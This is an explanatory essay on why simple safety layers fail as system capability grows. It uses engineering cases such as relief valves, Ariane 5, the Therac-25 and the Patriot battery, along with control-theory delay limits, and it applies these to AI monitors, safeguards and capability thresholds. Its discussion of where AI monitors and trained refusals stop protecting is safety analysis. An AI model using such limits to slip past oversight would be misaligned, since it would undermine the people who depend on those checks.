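# When simple safety layers stop working as system capability grows

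## What a safety layer is and what it means for one to break down

A safety layer is a part added to a system solely to prevent or limit harm from the rest of it. Examples include the relief valve on a boiler, the interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its guard, the e-mail filter that holds back infected attachments, and the clerk who must countersign large payments. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build comparable parts around their models, such as programs that check a model's output and block dangerous passages.

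Many such layers are simple and have worked for decades. Others, though unchanged, stopped protecting anyone because the system behind them had grown faster, larger or more skilled. This has happened in control engineering, computer security and machine learning. Engineers who handle dangerous chemicals have precise terms for such cases, so their standard example comes first.

### Sizing a relief valve

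A relief valve on a closed vessel stays shut during normal operation. When the pressure reaches a set value, the valve opens and lets gas escape until the pressure falls. Before choosing a valve, an engineer works out the worst upset the vessel could plausibly suffer, how fast that upset would produce gas, and how wide an opening would let the gas out at that rate.

Suppose a runaway reaction produces *g* kilograms of gas per second for each cubic metre of liquid, and a relief valve passes *k* kilograms per second for each square centimetre of opening. A vessel holding *V* cubic metres then produces gas at the rate *gV*, and a valve with an opening of *A* square centimetres can release it at the rate *kA*. The vessel survives as long as *gV* is no greater than *kA*. A valve sized for 10 cubic metres with 50% spare capacity gives protection up to 15. If the plant later installs a 12-cubic-metre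 vessel and keeps the valve, the reserve shrinks but the valve is still large enough. At 20 cubic metres, the vessel bursts even though the valve opens at the right pressure and passes its full rated flow.

*Capability* is what a system can do: its speed, reach, range of behaviour and skill at reaching a goal. In the reactor example, it is simply volume. *Demand* is what a layer must be able to do to keep a given system safe (*gV*), and *capacity* is what the layer can do (*kA*). *Breakdown* occurs when demand exceeds capacity, so that the layer no longer gives the protection people relied on it for. The *threshold* is the level of capability at which this happens, which is 15 cubic metres for the reactor.

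The demand on a safety layer can also be the rate at which a tank fills. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, formed after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, gives an example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). A tank 20 metres high fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. Its automatic trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, and in that time another 40 cubic metres arrive and raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the trip has to act at 19.92 metres. If the pumping rate doubled and the trip still acted at that level, 40 cubic metres would overflow, even though the trip would stop the flow as quickly as before.

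### What engineers accept as a protection layer

Process engineers count only some safety devices as independent protection layers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* reserves the term for a device, system or action that can stop a chain of events before it causes harm, regardless of what started the chain or what the other layers do. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* lists effectiveness, independence and auditability as the three criteria for deciding whether a safeguard qualifies.

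An effective layer can stop a given harm completely and in time, so an alarm alone is not a layer. The British guidance on fuel storage counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator who hears it and the valve or pump that ends the transfer as one loop. It gives credit for that loop only if the operator can notice, diagnose, plan and act before the process passes the point of no return. Effectiveness also depends on the harm. A bund, the wall around a storage tank, may keep spilled petrol out of the groundwater, but it does not prevent a vapour cloud from forming and exploding.

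Independence means that whatever causes a problem must not also disable the layer. If an overflow begins with a broken level gauge, an alarm that relies on the same gauge does not count as an independent layer. When a plant uses several layers, they should also be independent of one another. Auditability means that someone can check that the layer works and can keep checking over time. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, plants often don't consider auditability until someone has to carry out the audit.

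The valve on the enlarged vessel still meets most of these criteria. It is as independent as before, and it would pass a bench test. But it is no longer effective, and an audit of the valve alone will not reveal that because it leaves out the size of the vessel. AIChE addresses this by including "management of change" among the core attributes of a protection layer. In practice, this means a formal review whenever someone alters the plant.

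### Two curves and where they cross

Let *x* be capability, *D(x)* demand and *C(x)* capacity. A layer is adequate while *C(x)* is at least as large as *D(x)*, and the threshold is the lowest *x* at which demand exceeds capacity. Demand usually rises with capability, so whether the layer stays adequate depends on how capacity changes as capability grows.

A safety layer's capacity may stay fixed, as with the relief valve, in which case steady growth in demand will eventually exceed it. Capacity may also grow, but more slowly than demand. A cooling jacket removes heat through the wall of the vessel. For vessels of the same shape, the wall area grows as *V* to the power two-thirds, while the heat from the reaction grows as *V*, so the heat per unit of cooled wall grows as the cube root of volume. A jacket with twice the cooling it needs therefore has no reserve left at eight times the original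 volume. In other cases, capacity keeps pace with demand. A plant that expands by adding more small reactors, each with its own valve and jacket, has no such threshold, because the demand on each valve stays the same.

In April 1998, an explosion at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine workers. *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how the plant had scaled up production before the accident. In 1996 the owner, Morton International, moved production of a yellow fuel dye from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon kettles and made each batch about 9 percent bigger. Together, these changes reduced the cooled surface per gallon of reacting liquid by roughly 10 percent. Five of 25 batches overheated before the move, compared with three of six after it.

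With only six batches, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in six. Cooling had also been marginal for years. In 1991 operators were already writing on their batch sheets that it did not control the temperature. The Morton plant seems to have been close to its threshold already and to have moved a little further along the curve, rather than suddenly losing a comfortable margin. The threshold was not sharp either, since operators had brought every earlier batch back under control. The company had a management-of-change procedure but did not use it. On the day of the explosion the batch sheet still specified the 1,000-gallon kettle, with the old quantities crossed out and new ones written in.

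A process change can also reduce the demand on a safety layer. Morton's researchers in England had added one ingredient in four portions and let the reaction subside after each. The Paterson plant added everything at the start, which the CSB notes made the heat much harder to control. The plant made that decision in 1990, six years before it moved to the bigger kettles.

(A cooling jacket is not strictly a safety layer, because it also runs the process. The arithmetic is the same.)

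### Failures that are not breakdown

Layers also fail for other reasons, which need different remedies. The simplest is a random fault. In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two people. According to the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the accident began when the valve that vented gas during normal operation stuck shut. It stayed shut for the 18 minutes before the vessel burst, despite signals to open, and investigators could not establish why. A valve can stick as easily on a small vessel as on a large one, and a repair or a spare fixes the problem.

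The emergency relief valve on the same reactor did open. Pressure dipped, then climbed to 237 pounds per square inch, more than three times the vessel's limit. The CSB concluded that the relief system "functioned as designed but was undersized". The valve's opening measured about 4.2 square inches, and the runaway decomposition of the sugar in the vessel required at least 16.7. The layer had never been adequate for this upset, so its failure did not depend on any growth in the system. The years before the explosion were quiet only because the upset had not yet happened. Staff said they had based the relief design on another reactor's, but the plant had no record of the reasoning behind that design, and without such a record nobody can say where a layer's threshold lies.

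A safety layer of the right size can also fail because it is out of use, and a larger one would fail the same way. The CSB's *Heat exchanger rupture and ammonia release in Houston, Texas* (2011) describes such a failure at a Goodyear plant in 2008. Operators closed a valve that cut a heat exchanger off from its pressure relief so that maintenance workers could replace a burst disc. The workers finished that afternoon, but nobody reopened the valve. The next morning, an operator closed the one remaining outlet and ran steam through the exchanger, which ruptured and killed an employee.

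To call something a breakdown, one has to show that the layer, in working order and in use, would have contained the harm from the earlier system but does not contain the harm from the current one. Accidents seldom fit this definition neatly. Louisville combined a fault with a layer that had never been adequate. At Morton, the emergency discs meant to burst and vent the kettle were too small by design, regardless of how the later scale-up affected the cooling.

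### Simple layers and dynamic systems

A *simple* layer has a fixed rule, little memory and no model of the system it guards. The relief valve at Louisville opened at 75 pounds per square inch, and would have done so whether the pressure took a day or a second to build and whether the gas came from boiling water or decomposing sugar. A more complex layer might track the temperature, estimate when the reaction would run away and start cooling before then.

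Simple safety layers are often preferable because a fixed rule is easy to audit and can act faster than any person. The British guidance credits an ordinary alarm with a human response with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, but this limit does not apply to relief valves. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of automated fuel injection, where engineers can set strict limits in advance and enforce them by program because the task is narrow and too fast for human supervision. The designer must know the system and get enough feedback from it. They argue that designing such limits becomes impossible if the context changes or the range of action is open. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a fixed rule may still work outside its *operating envelope*, the range of conditions for which it was designed and tested, but that nobody has shown it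 will.

A system is *dynamic* when its present action shapes what is possible later. A line of bottles being checked for cracks is not dynamic, because each bottle arrives independently and a missed crack affects only that bottle. A reacting kettle is dynamic because the heat from the reaction rises exponentially with temperature, while the heat its cooling jacket removes rises only linearly, so above a certain temperature even full cooling can't catch up. Operators usually switched from steam to cooling water at 70 to 80°C, which had been enough to control the reaction in other batches. On the night of the Morton explosion, the operators on duty left the steam on longer and switched at about 100°C. The valves were fully open and the water was flowing, but the kettle exploded thirteen minutes later.

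### The AI terms

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces text, a small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and *training* adjusts those numbers. Developers first train a model to predict existing text and then shape how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one common method for this second step. People compare a model's answers, and their preferences are turned into a score called a *reward*. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method does not require the model to want the reward.

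*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards goals, carry out tasks of many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. Agents are dynamic systems in the sense above, since a file deleted at the third step is still missing at the fortieth. Many models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act.

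A *monitor* is a safety layer that watches a model and raises an alarm or intervenes. It can draw on hardware, user prompts, the model's internal computations or its outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some monitors are language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. A person may review doubtful cases, though this is slow. Other safety layers include permission systems and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can access.

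*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a "safeguard" as any technical measure or process designed to prevent AI systems from causing harm, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. But a trained refusal fails a process engineer's test of independence, however useful it may be, because it is stored in the same weights as the behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

*Oversight* means finding out what an AI system is doing and being able to correct it. The *overseer* is the person or AI model that judges another model's work. Usage varies. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures taken before or during operation and "oversight" mostly for governance and later review. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if some form of control supports it.

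AI developers also use "threshold" to mean a capability level, chosen in advance, at which a model must have safeguards that the developer has assessed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum test whether a new model has crossed one, for example by being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. The capability level at which a particular safety layer breaks down depends on the layer and the model, whether or not anyone has measured it. A developer's threshold protects people only if it is below that level.

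## Layers built on assumptions that a stronger system makes false

A safety layer's specification gives some of its operating limits, such as the highest pressure a valve can take. Other limits depend on facts about the surrounding system that happened to be true and that nobody recorded. For example, a clerk who countersigns large payments can examine each one properly while the firm makes thirty a day. Nobody wrote down that the check depends on this volume, so the firm may discover the limit only when it makes three hundred payments a day.

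An *unstated assumption* is a fact that a safety layer depends on but that no specification, test or warning mentions. It can stay true for decades because the system is too slow or too limited to make it false. An engineer can calculate when a vessel will outgrow its relief valve, but nobody calculates when a system will outgrow an unstated assumption, because nobody knows the calculation is needed.

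### Ariane 5, flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to two identical computers that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their design, and especially their software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One computer supplied the flight data while the other ran alongside as a spare.

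Part of the software aligned the instruments before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it this way for earlier Ariane models because, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more. They let the code run until the ground equipment was back in control. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown that did not need it, but the project kept it so that the old and new rockets would have the same software.

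The alignment code calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had searched the code for conversions that might fail this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the velocity number. A design target limited the computer's workload to 80%, and they reasoned that the three unprotected variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

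On Ariane 4 the value stayed within the limit, because the rocket could not gain enough horizontal velocity in 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast and passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, ten seconds before the code would have stopped running. If the number grew steadily with time, Ariane 4 reached a little over a quarter of the limit, and the threshold was a rocket that gained horizontal velocity almost four times as fast. (The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since a rocket's velocity does not grow evenly.)

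The failed conversion affected a number that nobody needed in flight, but a safety layer turned it into the loss of the rocket. The specification required a computer that detected any error to report it, store the details and shut down so that the spare could take over. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, which is unlikely to hit both units at once. But both units were running the same code on the same flight, and the same error had shut down the spare a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces then broke the rocket apart.

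The shutdown rule therefore depended on error signals coming only from broken hardware, which was no longer true on the faster rocket. Both computers had working hardware when they switched themselves off. The rocket's self-destruct system did work as designed. It fired when the links between the boosters and the main stage broke, a trigger that did not depend on the rocket's acceleration.

The units had passed demanding equipment tests, some harsher than Ariane 5 required, but no test included the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' requirements. The partners had also planned to include the real units in a simulation of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. After the accident, simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

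### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

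The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays it used a current about 100 times as strong and placed a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The great danger was that the strong beam would come on with the turntable in the wrong position. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

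In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within the roughly eight seconds that the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the software missed the correction and kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part registered it and moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

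The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did, because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient, and both men died from their overdoses.

The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly. The operator had become faster with experience, and AECL had shortened data entry before installing the first machine because operators complained that it took too long. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could trigger the fault at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until he learned that the editing had to be fast.

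The Therac-20 software contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, a physicist had noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual editing sequences triggered the error and that the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The older machine's good safety record therefore reflected its interlocks as well as its software, and using that record as evidence for the software alone relied on an unstated assumption.

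AECL did write down a related assumption in its March 1983 safety analysis, where it left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

The Therac-25 is a less clear example of growing capability than Ariane 5. The relevant change was that software controlled more of the machine. Its maximum beam energy was also higher than the Therac-20's, but that did not cause the accidents. On the older models, software had mostly added convenience to hardware that could run without it. The Therac-25 relied on software for nearly all of its safety, so checks that had been good enough when backed by interlocks now had to catch every dangerous error on their own. Correcting the error found at Tyler would not have been enough, because a different software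 error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. Among other changes, AECL eventually added a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the area did not fire. According to the US General Accounting Office report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours and was looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

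The Army originally designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. It expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and searched only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in ticks of a tenth of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, so the computer's 24-bit format cut it short. Each tick therefore added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds, and after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the total was about 0.34 seconds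 (Arnold, 2000, *The Patriot Missile Failure*). A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

More generally, if *v* is the target's speed, *T* the running time and *e* the clock's proportional error (a little under one part in a million), the range gate is off by *veT*. GAO calculated the shift for a Scud, apparently using a speed of about 2,000 metres per second:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
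|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system loses a Scud when the gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours of running. The Army could have calculated this two weeks before the attack, when its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data on 11 February showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not calculate how long a battery could safely run. They assumed users would not run the system long enough to lose targets. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

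It is less clear that this failure belongs with the other two. A safety layer guards against harm from the rest of its own system, and a Scud is not part of the Patriot's system. The comparison works only if we treat the incoming missile as the guarded system and its speed as capability. The Patriot did face faster targets than before, but the outcome at Dhahran was decided by how long the crew had run the computer, not by the Scud's speed. By GAO's arithmetic, even a Mach 2 target would have fallen outside a gate of the same size after about 50 hours, and the battery had been running for twice that long. An hour after a restart, the gate for the same Scud would have been only 7 metres off.

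Target speed did matter indirectly. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the computer makes the same proportional error in timing both pulses, the errors almost cancel, however long it has been running. Programmers then changed the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles and added a more accurate time conversion. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer was now subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the layer became sensitive to how long it had been running.

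The Patriot is therefore a good example of an unstated assumption but weak evidence that growing capability breaks safety layers. Even with a correct clock, it might not have saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the engagements that the Army believed successful. The Army had collected too little data to settle how well the system worked.

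### Whether these were just engineering errors

One could object that all three failures were ordinary engineering mistakes and give no evidence about capability. Engineers left a conversion unprotected, a programmer wrote code that missed an edit, and other programmers did not insert a subroutine everywhere it was needed. Lions attributes the loss of Ariane 5 to specification and design errors. Leveson and Turner report that one person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, apparently with very little documentation. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, whether or not the systems change.

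Some of these errors were harmless until the system became more capable, and Ariane 5 is a good example. On Ariane 4, leaving the variable unprotected saved computing capacity and was safe because the value could not reach the limit. The same code became dangerous when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, a faster rocket. Still, the original decision was not entirely sound. Lions found that nobody had analysed or fully understood which values the variable might take after lift-off, so the engineers could not tell when their assumption would stop being true.

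Better programming might not have helped. The supplier of Ariane's guidance computers followed its specification, which required the shutdown. Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual, and most computer-related accidents come from missing requirements or conditions the designers did not handle properly. Reviewers who check only whether code meets its specification will miss such problems.

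The reply is weaker for the Therac-25. Its software was faulty on the older machine too, but the interlocks there prevented the consequences. At Dhahran, the errors had cancelled out harmlessly until a botched upgrade and long running times made them dangerous, and the target's speed mattered less. Only Ariane 5 is a clear case of a stronger system making an acceptable design dangerous. Three famous failures also can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates reused parts that keep working.

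The cases show that a good record provides little evidence about conditions outside the operating envelope. Every successful Ariane 4 flight was evidence that the guidance software worked at Ariane 4's speeds. More such flights would have made engineers more confident without testing the assumption that failed on Ariane 5.

### Writing down where each assumption fails

Lions recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive and check those assumptions against the equipment's limits. The board also wanted a mandatory statement of limitations for every mission-critical device. For the three cases, a short list would have been enough:

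| Case | Assumption | Where it fails | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The velocity number fits in 16 bits while the alignment code runs | Above 32,767 | It passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off |
| Therac-25 | The software never sets the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position | One occurrence | The same error had repeatedly tripped fuses on a Therac-20 |
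| Patriot | Crews restart the computer before the clock error matters | About 20 hours | The battery ran for over 100 hours |

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes a method in which engineers record the assumptions behind each safety decision and monitor them while the system is in use. For changes they can foresee, they decide in advance what should trigger a review. They also check regularly for unplanned changes.

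Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. It must work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, and the documents explain that this is because commercial aircraft can fly at up to 600 knots. If faster airliners enter service, engineers can see which requirement to revisit and which design decisions depend on it. TCAS must also handle traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. The engineers expected traffic to reach that density by 1990 and then not to exceed it for 20 years.

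Leveson advises engineers to ask whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime, rather than how likely it is to fail. The Therac-25 safety analysis gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy. This made the danger look negligible, but the analysis had left out the software errors that later caused overdoses. Asking whether the software could ever select the wrong energy would have kept the danger under consideration. An inability argument, which says that an AI model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause some harm, should likewise state the level of skill at which the argument fails.

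Making sure the list is complete is harder. Ariane's engineers had identified the variable that later failed, but they lacked a figure for how large it could become in flight, and the justification for leaving it unprotected did not appear in the source code. Lions found that the volume of documentation had hidden the decision from outside reviewers. A longer list does not solve that problem. Leveson points out that before the shuttle Columbia was lost, NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 safety measures every month, none of which helped predict the loss.

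Tests under the new conditions can reveal assumptions that nobody has listed. Feeding Ariane 5's expected trajectory into the real guidance unit would have made the unit shut down on the ground, even if nobody had known about the 16-bit limit. The Therac-25 needed a test with a fast typist, and the Patriot needed one that lasted several days. The Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot only after the attack on Dhahran.

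## Layers that respond too late

A safety layer can have accurate readings, correct logic and enough force, and still fail because it acts too late. Sometimes the problem grows faster than the layer can react. In other cases the layer reacts at once, but the system needs more room to stop than the layer allows. Engineers can often use two or three numbers to calculate the threshold beyond which a layer will act too late.

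### How much delay a correction can tolerate

Let *y* measure how far a system has strayed from where it should be, such as the tilt of a stick balanced on someone's palm. Left alone, *y* grows at a rate *a* times its present size, so a large tilt grows faster than a small one. A simple layer pushes back in proportion to the tilt, with strength *k*. If it could see the present tilt, any *k* larger than *a* would bring the stick upright. A layer with a delay of *T* seconds responds to an old tilt instead:

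*y*′(*t*) = *a* *y*(*t*) − *k* *y*(*t* − *T*)

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that this system settles only if *T* is shorter than arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²). They also show that this limit is always below 1/*a*, so the system can be stable only if *aT* is less than 1, whatever strength the designer chooses.

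A weak correction can't keep up, because the tilt has grown by the time the correction arrives. A strong correction has enough force but continues after the stick is upright, since the layer is still responding to the earlier tilt. It pushes the stick over to the other side, and each swing is larger than the last. Designers who find a layer too weak may want to make it stronger, but that reduces the delay it can tolerate:

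| Strength of the correction (*k*) | *aT* must stay below |
|---|---|
| 1.1 *a* | 0.94 |
| 2 *a* | 0.60 |
| 5 *a* | 0.28 |
| 10 *a* | 0.15 |

For a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is a growth rate of 5 per second, at which a deviation doubles every 0.14 seconds. If the deviation doubles once a second, *aT* (the growth rate times the delay) is 0.14 and almost any reasonable correction works, but if it doubles every tenth of a second, *aT* is 1.4 and no correction works. Capability here is the growth rate, so a faster system needs a quicker response, while a person's reaction time stays about the same.

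This limit applies to a layer that responds only to the size of the deviation. Someone balancing a stick also responds to how fast it is tipping. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the shortest stick that such a person can balance as ¾*gT*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is 29 centimetres. In terms of growth rate, *aT* can reach about 1.4 instead of 1, so responding to the speed of tipping raises the limit without removing it.

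Kovacs and colleagues tested this on 27 people, who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse while the program added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick they could balance grew with the square of the delay, as the formula predicts. People need a longer stick than the formula gives, because they misjudge both the tilt and their own movements. With a 0.3-second delay, allowing for a 10% error in the response to the tilt raises the model's minimum length from 0.7 to 1.7 metres. A safety layer that operates close to its delay limit therefore has little room for other errors.

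### Predicting across the delay

A layer with a model of the system can respond to where the system will be instead of where it was. It estimates the present state from its sensors and predicts the state *T* seconds ahead, including the effect of corrections it has sent that have not yet arrived. It then chooses the new correction to suit the predicted state. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that this works for a broad class of equations, including those for diffusion and chemical reactions, even when the system's behaviour changes over time and the layer has only a few sensors.

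With a perfect model and perfect readings, prediction would remove the delay limit. In practice, prediction multiplies any error in the readings by *e* to the power *aT*. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that, in a model of a person balancing a stick, every controller amplifies noise in the readings by at least this factor in the worst case. The factor is 2.7 when *aT* is 1, 7.4 when it is 2 and 20 when it is 3. So prediction removes the fixed limit, but it amplifies errors by an amount that rises exponentially with the system's growth rate.

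The cost also depends on what the layer observes. Leong and Doyle point out that a stick is harder to balance if you look at a point near the bottom. For a stick with an effective length of one metre and a delay of 0.3 seconds, their formula gives a minimum amplification of about 2.6 for someone watching the top. For someone watching the middle, it is about 15. (A separate result, the data-rate theorem, says how much information a layer needs per second.)

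A layer that predicts is also no longer simple in the sense used here, because it contains a model that someone has to build, check and update whenever the system changes, whereas the proportional layer needed only one number.

### Stein's argument and the X-29

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, gave a more general account of these limits in *Respect the Unstable*, a December 1989 lecture to other control engineers. He based his argument on a result by Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers.

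Bode's result concerns *sensitivity*, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine-tenths of the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. The value *S* depends on the frequency ω, because a controller may suppress a slow drift well and make a rapid vibration worse. For a system with one unstable motion that grows at rate *a*, Bode's integral is

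∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = π*a*

over all frequencies from zero upwards. For a stable system, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so every improvement at one frequency costs an equal amount elsewhere. An unstable system has an additional cost of π*a* to pay. In the published version of the lecture, Stein (2003) compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but can't get rid of it.

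Stable systems show the trade-off too. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared several controllers for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. Making the controller respond over a 50% wider range of frequencies helped it suppress slow disturbances, but raised its peak amplification, at somewhat higher frequencies, from 1.9 to 3.3. Halving the original range lowered the peak to 1.3.

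Hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, because sensors lag, computers take samples at intervals, and metal bends. Nearly all of the added sensitivity has to fit below that frequency, so the controller can't make it harmless by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies. If Ω is the available bandwidth, *a* is the growth rate, and the controller spreads the added sensitivity evenly, the sensitivity can be no lower than *e* to the power π*a*/Ω. How hard the system is to control therefore depends on the ratio of growth rate to bandwidth. Stein puts human bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second and calculates that sensitivity rises steeply when a person balances a stick shorter than about a foot and a half.

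Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed to make it more efficient. The point where lift effectively acts on a wing moves far forward when an aircraft slows to subsonic speed, so the X-29 was much more unstable at those speeds. In some conditions a change in pitch grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. A pilot with a delay of 0.2 seconds would have an *aT* of 1.2, which is too high for a simple proportional response and leaves little margin even for a pilot who also responds to the speed of the motion. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not do for long.

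The X-29 therefore depended on its flight computers. (A flight controller also steers, so it is more than a safety layer, but the limits on its response are the same.) Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and wanted good control up to 3 radians per second. The lowest possible peak sensitivity is then

exp((π × 6 + 3) / 40) ≈ 1.7

Stein gives the figure as about 1.75, so at best some disturbances would be about three-quarters larger than they would be without feedback. Doubling the growth rate on the same hardware would raise the figure to 2.8.

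Military specifications also called for a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase margin is the extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable, and Stein's idealised controller could achieve at most 35 degrees. Several design teams had spent a long time looking for a better controller and arguing about why they couldn't find one. According to Stein, a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown them at the start that none existed. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. It then completed 374 test flights without incident, so a system can fall short of a required margin without breaking down. Stein suggested that future designs should have an available bandwidth at least ten times the growth rate, compared with less than seven times for the X-29.

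NASA later checked the analysis against detailed models of the aircraft. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* confirmed the figure of 40 radians per second but not Stein's explanation. Stein had attributed the figure to bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer found that it came mainly from the interaction between the actuators, which move the control surfaces, and the control program. One part of that program had raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second, so someone who looked only at the hardware would have underestimated it. A layer's capacity can therefore depend on its design as well as its hardware.

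Grauer's figures also show that the delay the aircraft can tolerate depends on flight conditions. At about a quarter of the speed of sound, the main control system had a phase margin of 49 degrees, so it could tolerate roughly 0.2 seconds of extra delay. At nine-tenths of the speed of sound, the margin was 35 degrees and the motion was faster, with the pitch growth rate up from 1.5 to 5.1 per second, so an extra 0.04 seconds would have made the aircraft unstable.

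Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, and found it too imprecise for design work. Assumptions based on the hardware made the X-59 look more robust than the detailed models did, though those models still showed acceptable margins. Bode's integral is exact, but engineers have to estimate the bandwidth they put into Stein's formula. The formula is useful as an early warning that a design will be difficult, but engineers still need detailed simulation to find out whether it will work.

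### When the correction has limited force

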